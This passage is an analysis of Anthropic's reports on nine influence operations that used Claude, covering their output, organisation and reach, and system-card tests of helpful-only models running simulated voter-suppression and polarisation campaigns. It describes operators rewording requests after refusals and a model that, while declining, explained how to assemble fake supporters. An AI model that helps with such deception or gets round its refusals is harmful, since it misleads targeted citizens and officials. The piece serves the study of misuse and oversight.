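One person in Bangladesh had Claude write fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. About a hundred batches produced at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions. A determined person could write 300 short false stories by hand in a few months. It would be much harder to also illustrate them, turn them into videos and schedule the uploads, and here software handled most of the work.

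LKM registered its sites in mid-2025, and Anthropic stopped the operation at some point between December 2025 and August 2026. The operation's 8,913 articles average very roughly 20 to 60 a day over that period, or one on each site every one to three days. A dozen low-paid rewriters could keep up that pace in one language but would struggle to do so in about 20, so Claude may have helped LKM more by writing in many languages than by saving writing time.

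Claude also read and sorted material faster than a small team could by hand. The MEK-linked group used it to analyse about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, and to sort its targets by city, age, occupation and arrest history.

The number of fake accounts has not obviously grown. The UAE-linked user managed about 300 and the Malaysian platform about a thousand. Team Jorge had already claimed in 2022 that one operator could run 300 profiles.

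The Claude cases lack a before-and-after comparison, but a study from outside Anthropic has one. *Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) compares articles from DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, before and after it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles in 2023. After the switch, the site published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, articles from the AI period were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

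This is only one site, and something else, such as a bigger budget, might have changed at the same time. The survey also didn't measure whether people would have found the articles on their own. Still, the result fits the Claude cases well. AI probably lets each person produce more propaganda, and the extra articles don't seem worse than the old ones.

### Better organisation

Claude wrote manuals, staff rules and target lists for several of the operations, and one operator was building a course to teach the method to others. A manual improves an operation only if people follow it, and Anthropic can rarely see whether they do. The Iranian institutions already had budgets, staff and an official doctrine that treats propaganda as a religious duty. They may never have used some of what Claude wrote for them.

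The evidence is better where Claude itself was following the instructions. The UAE-linked user's campaign file shaped hundreds of sessions, and the MEK-linked group's shared agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. This made the work more consistent, because the operators didn't have to explain the campaign again every time or rely on a new recruit to remember the rules.

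Claude did not make the accounts much harder to spot. On 4 June 2026, X accounts in the UAE-linked campaign posted nearly identical graphics under the same hashtag. Most of LKM's fake commenters had joined X in June or July 2025. Investigators were looking for these signs long before language models. One might have expected an operation with a detailed doctrine file to avoid them.

The gain was probably also smaller for states than for people working alone. RT already employs editors, and an Iranian ministry can assign officials to write a plan, but the person in Bangladesh had no such staff. Anthropic's remark that Claude let "low-resourced actors" work at a much larger scale applies better to that person than to a state broadcaster.

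### How far the content travelled

Anthropic gave eight of the nine operations a rating on the Breakout Scale. It published none for the Russian state-media case.

| Operation | Breakout category | What Anthropic reports about reach |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | One | Stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |
| LKM | Two | Little visible engagement with most of the content |
| Malaysia | Two | The operators' own dashboard showed millions of views for one official, which Anthropic could not verify |
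| MEK | Two | Used the group's own television, radio and social media; real engagement unknown |
| Iran | Three | Sympathetic channels on the messaging app Eitaa and other platforms carried the content |
| Bangladesh | Three | Matching videos on several channels across three platforms; no evidence of a wider audience |
| UAE | Three | Active on several platforms; no confirmation that testimony or dossiers reached their targets |
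| Central African Republic | Four | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram channels and local news outlets |
| Russian state media | No rating | One matching Telegram post had about 2,000 views; at least one text aired |

Some of these ratings look too high, because Category Three requires several communities on each platform. In the Bangladesh case, Anthropic found the videos on several platforms but no sign that they had reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. If those accounts all served Awami League supporters, the operation belongs in Category Two. The UAE rating also looks doubtful, because Anthropic justifies it only by saying that the activity ran on several platforms. The Iranian rating is easier to defend if the sympathetic channels had followings of their own, but they may all have served the same pro-government community.

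The MEK operation got a Two even though the group has television and radio stations. That is correct under the scale's rules because the content stayed in the group's own outlets. The same reasoning would lower the Bangladesh and UAE operations to Two.

For the same reason, daily broadcasts on Radio Lengo Songo would not justify a Four by themselves, because the station was part of the operation. The better argument for a Four is that other local outlets carried the material. The operators had also arranged airtime on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian state training programme for journalists. Anthropic gives no listening figures for either station.

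Anthropic says that the widest authentic reach came where state media distributed the content, but those outlets had their audiences before their staff used Claude. A viewer who sees a Claude-written caption on RT is watching because of RT, and without Claude would probably have seen a caption written by a person. Showing that Claude made the broadcasts more effective would require comparing the Claude-assisted items with the rest, and Anthropic doesn't know what share of the outlets' output involved Claude. The Telegram post with about 2,000 views was the only exact match Anthropic found for that text, although RIA Novosti ran similar headlines and other pro-Kremlin publications repeated its article.

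The millions of views in the Malaysian case are no better as evidence, because the platform existed to generate artificial views. The count might be high because the software worked, even if no more people watched anything.

### Low reach after months online

An early ban may explain the low reach of some operations, but it is a less convincing explanation for LKM. Anthropic says it disrupted the network before it could build an authentic audience, but the sites were publishing by September 2025 and the ban came in December at the earliest, so the network had at least three months, and possibly most of a year, to find readers. LKM is the best evidence among the nine cases that AI-written news can fail for lack of interest. The Malaysian operators had less time because they registered their fake news site only in May 2026.

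Other companies have reported similarly small audiences. In *Cheap Tricks* (November 2025), Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, examined nine ongoing influence operations, including some it linked to China and Russia. It found that they had adopted AI for text, images, video and translation, but that much of the material was poor and drew little engagement. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes a covert foreign operation that tried to exploit worries many Americans already had about data centres and energy prices, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had meaningfully spread beyond its own activity.

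Graphika studies what appears in public, while OpenAI and Anthropic can also see how people use their own models. Their agreement is more persuasive because they draw on different evidence, though all three could miss an operation that real users accept as genuine.

Small audiences can matter too. The MEK-linked group used Claude to hold live conversations with people who knew the activist it was imitating, and its impersonation accounts sent one fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. That is a lot of people to deceive in private, especially when some of them live under a government that might arrest them. Anthropic believes the contacts did not know they were dealing with an AI-assisted account, but it does not report whether the conversations changed what any of them thought or did.

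The closest state-linked equivalent is the UAE case, where the intended readers included UN officials. A dossier that changed one official's mind could have had more effect than all 300 fake accounts, but there is no evidence that this happened.

### Can Claude run a campaign by itself?

People chose the targets and messages in most of the reported cases. Anthropic also tests whether its models could run an operation without people, and publishes the results in the system cards that accompany its new models. Anthropic introduced the test in April in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to run an operation on simulated social media, with moderators and opponents obstructing it, according to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an online summary.

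Anthropic has since revised the method, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model, describes the new version. The model gets tools for opening or acquiring accounts, posting, and tracking results, and must keep a campaign going for several simulated weeks despite bans and limits on how often it can post. In one scenario, it tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. In the other, it looks for divisions between groups in a country and writes emotional messages to inflame them.

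Each scenario runs eight times at each of three levels of difficulty, with more personas, more platforms and longer campaigns at the higher levels. The scores below are medians out of 32 at the hardest level. All come from "helpful-only" versions of Claude, which have had less training to refuse harmful requests, because the aim is to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
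|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, places that model above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic compares the results with two thresholds. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10 percent human oversight, and can build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing. Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive.

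It gave two reasons. First, the model scored at or near the top of what the test can measure, so the test no longer separates models well around the threshold. Second, Claude played the users being targeted, and simulated users cannot show whether a real person would come to trust a persona or keep a new belief afterwards.

The objection about simulated users is strong, because a model's success at persuading copies of a similar model may show nothing about whether it can persuade real people. The scores being near the ceiling is a weaker reason for doubt. The test may have been too easy to show how capable the model is, but near-perfect scores hardly suggest that it is incapable. The scores are good evidence that a cooperative Mythos 5.1 could handle the routine work of a campaign, but almost no evidence about its effect on people.

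Customers get a model trained to refuse harmful requests, not the helpful-only version, and Anthropic found that extra safety instructions on its own chat site further improved how Opus 5 handled such requests. Models handle them less reliably in long conversations. Mythos 5.1 declined nearly all of 300 single requests for help with election abuse, but Anthropic judged its behaviour appropriate in only about 90 percent of the longer test conversations. In one, a tester kept rewording a request for a list of invented supporters. The model never wrote the list, but while declining it explained how to put one together. The operators in the Malaysian case had also kept rewording their requests after Claude refused. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 on influence operations in longer conversations.

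The nine real operations used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos, so the reported cases could not have shown the ability described in the newest test results.

### Chosen cases and unmonitored models

Anthropic warns that the cases it selected "aren't typical misuse". The selection probably makes the average operation look more sophisticated than it is, since Anthropic would be unlikely to write a case study about someone who asked Claude for twenty ordinary tweets. Without a total number of such requests, nobody can work out how often Claude fulfills or refuses them.

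Anthropic is also reporting on its own product. It has an interest in showing that its investigators catch people, and a claim that Claude can replace an office full of planners is flattering to Claude as well as alarming. This interest is no reason to think the cases are false, and outside evidence supports parts of several of them, but the missing comparisons would be more credible from someone else.

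David Agranovich, who has worked on countering influence operations at Meta, has replied to criticism by pointing out that the cases are known only because Anthropic disclosed them. If every disclosure brought only bad publicity, companies would have good reason to stay quiet, and outsiders would know even less. But Anthropic could also publish how many operations it banned, how many it rated in each Breakout category and how often Claude refused.

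Even complete figures from Anthropic would cover only Claude. The invoices that All Eyes on Wagner obtained show subscriptions to both ChatGPT and Claude, and the Bangladeshi operator probably took Claude's image descriptions to another company's model. Operators can also download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, where no company can see the requests or ban the account. A careful state agency has good reason to work this way, so the operations that Anthropic catches may be the less careful ones.
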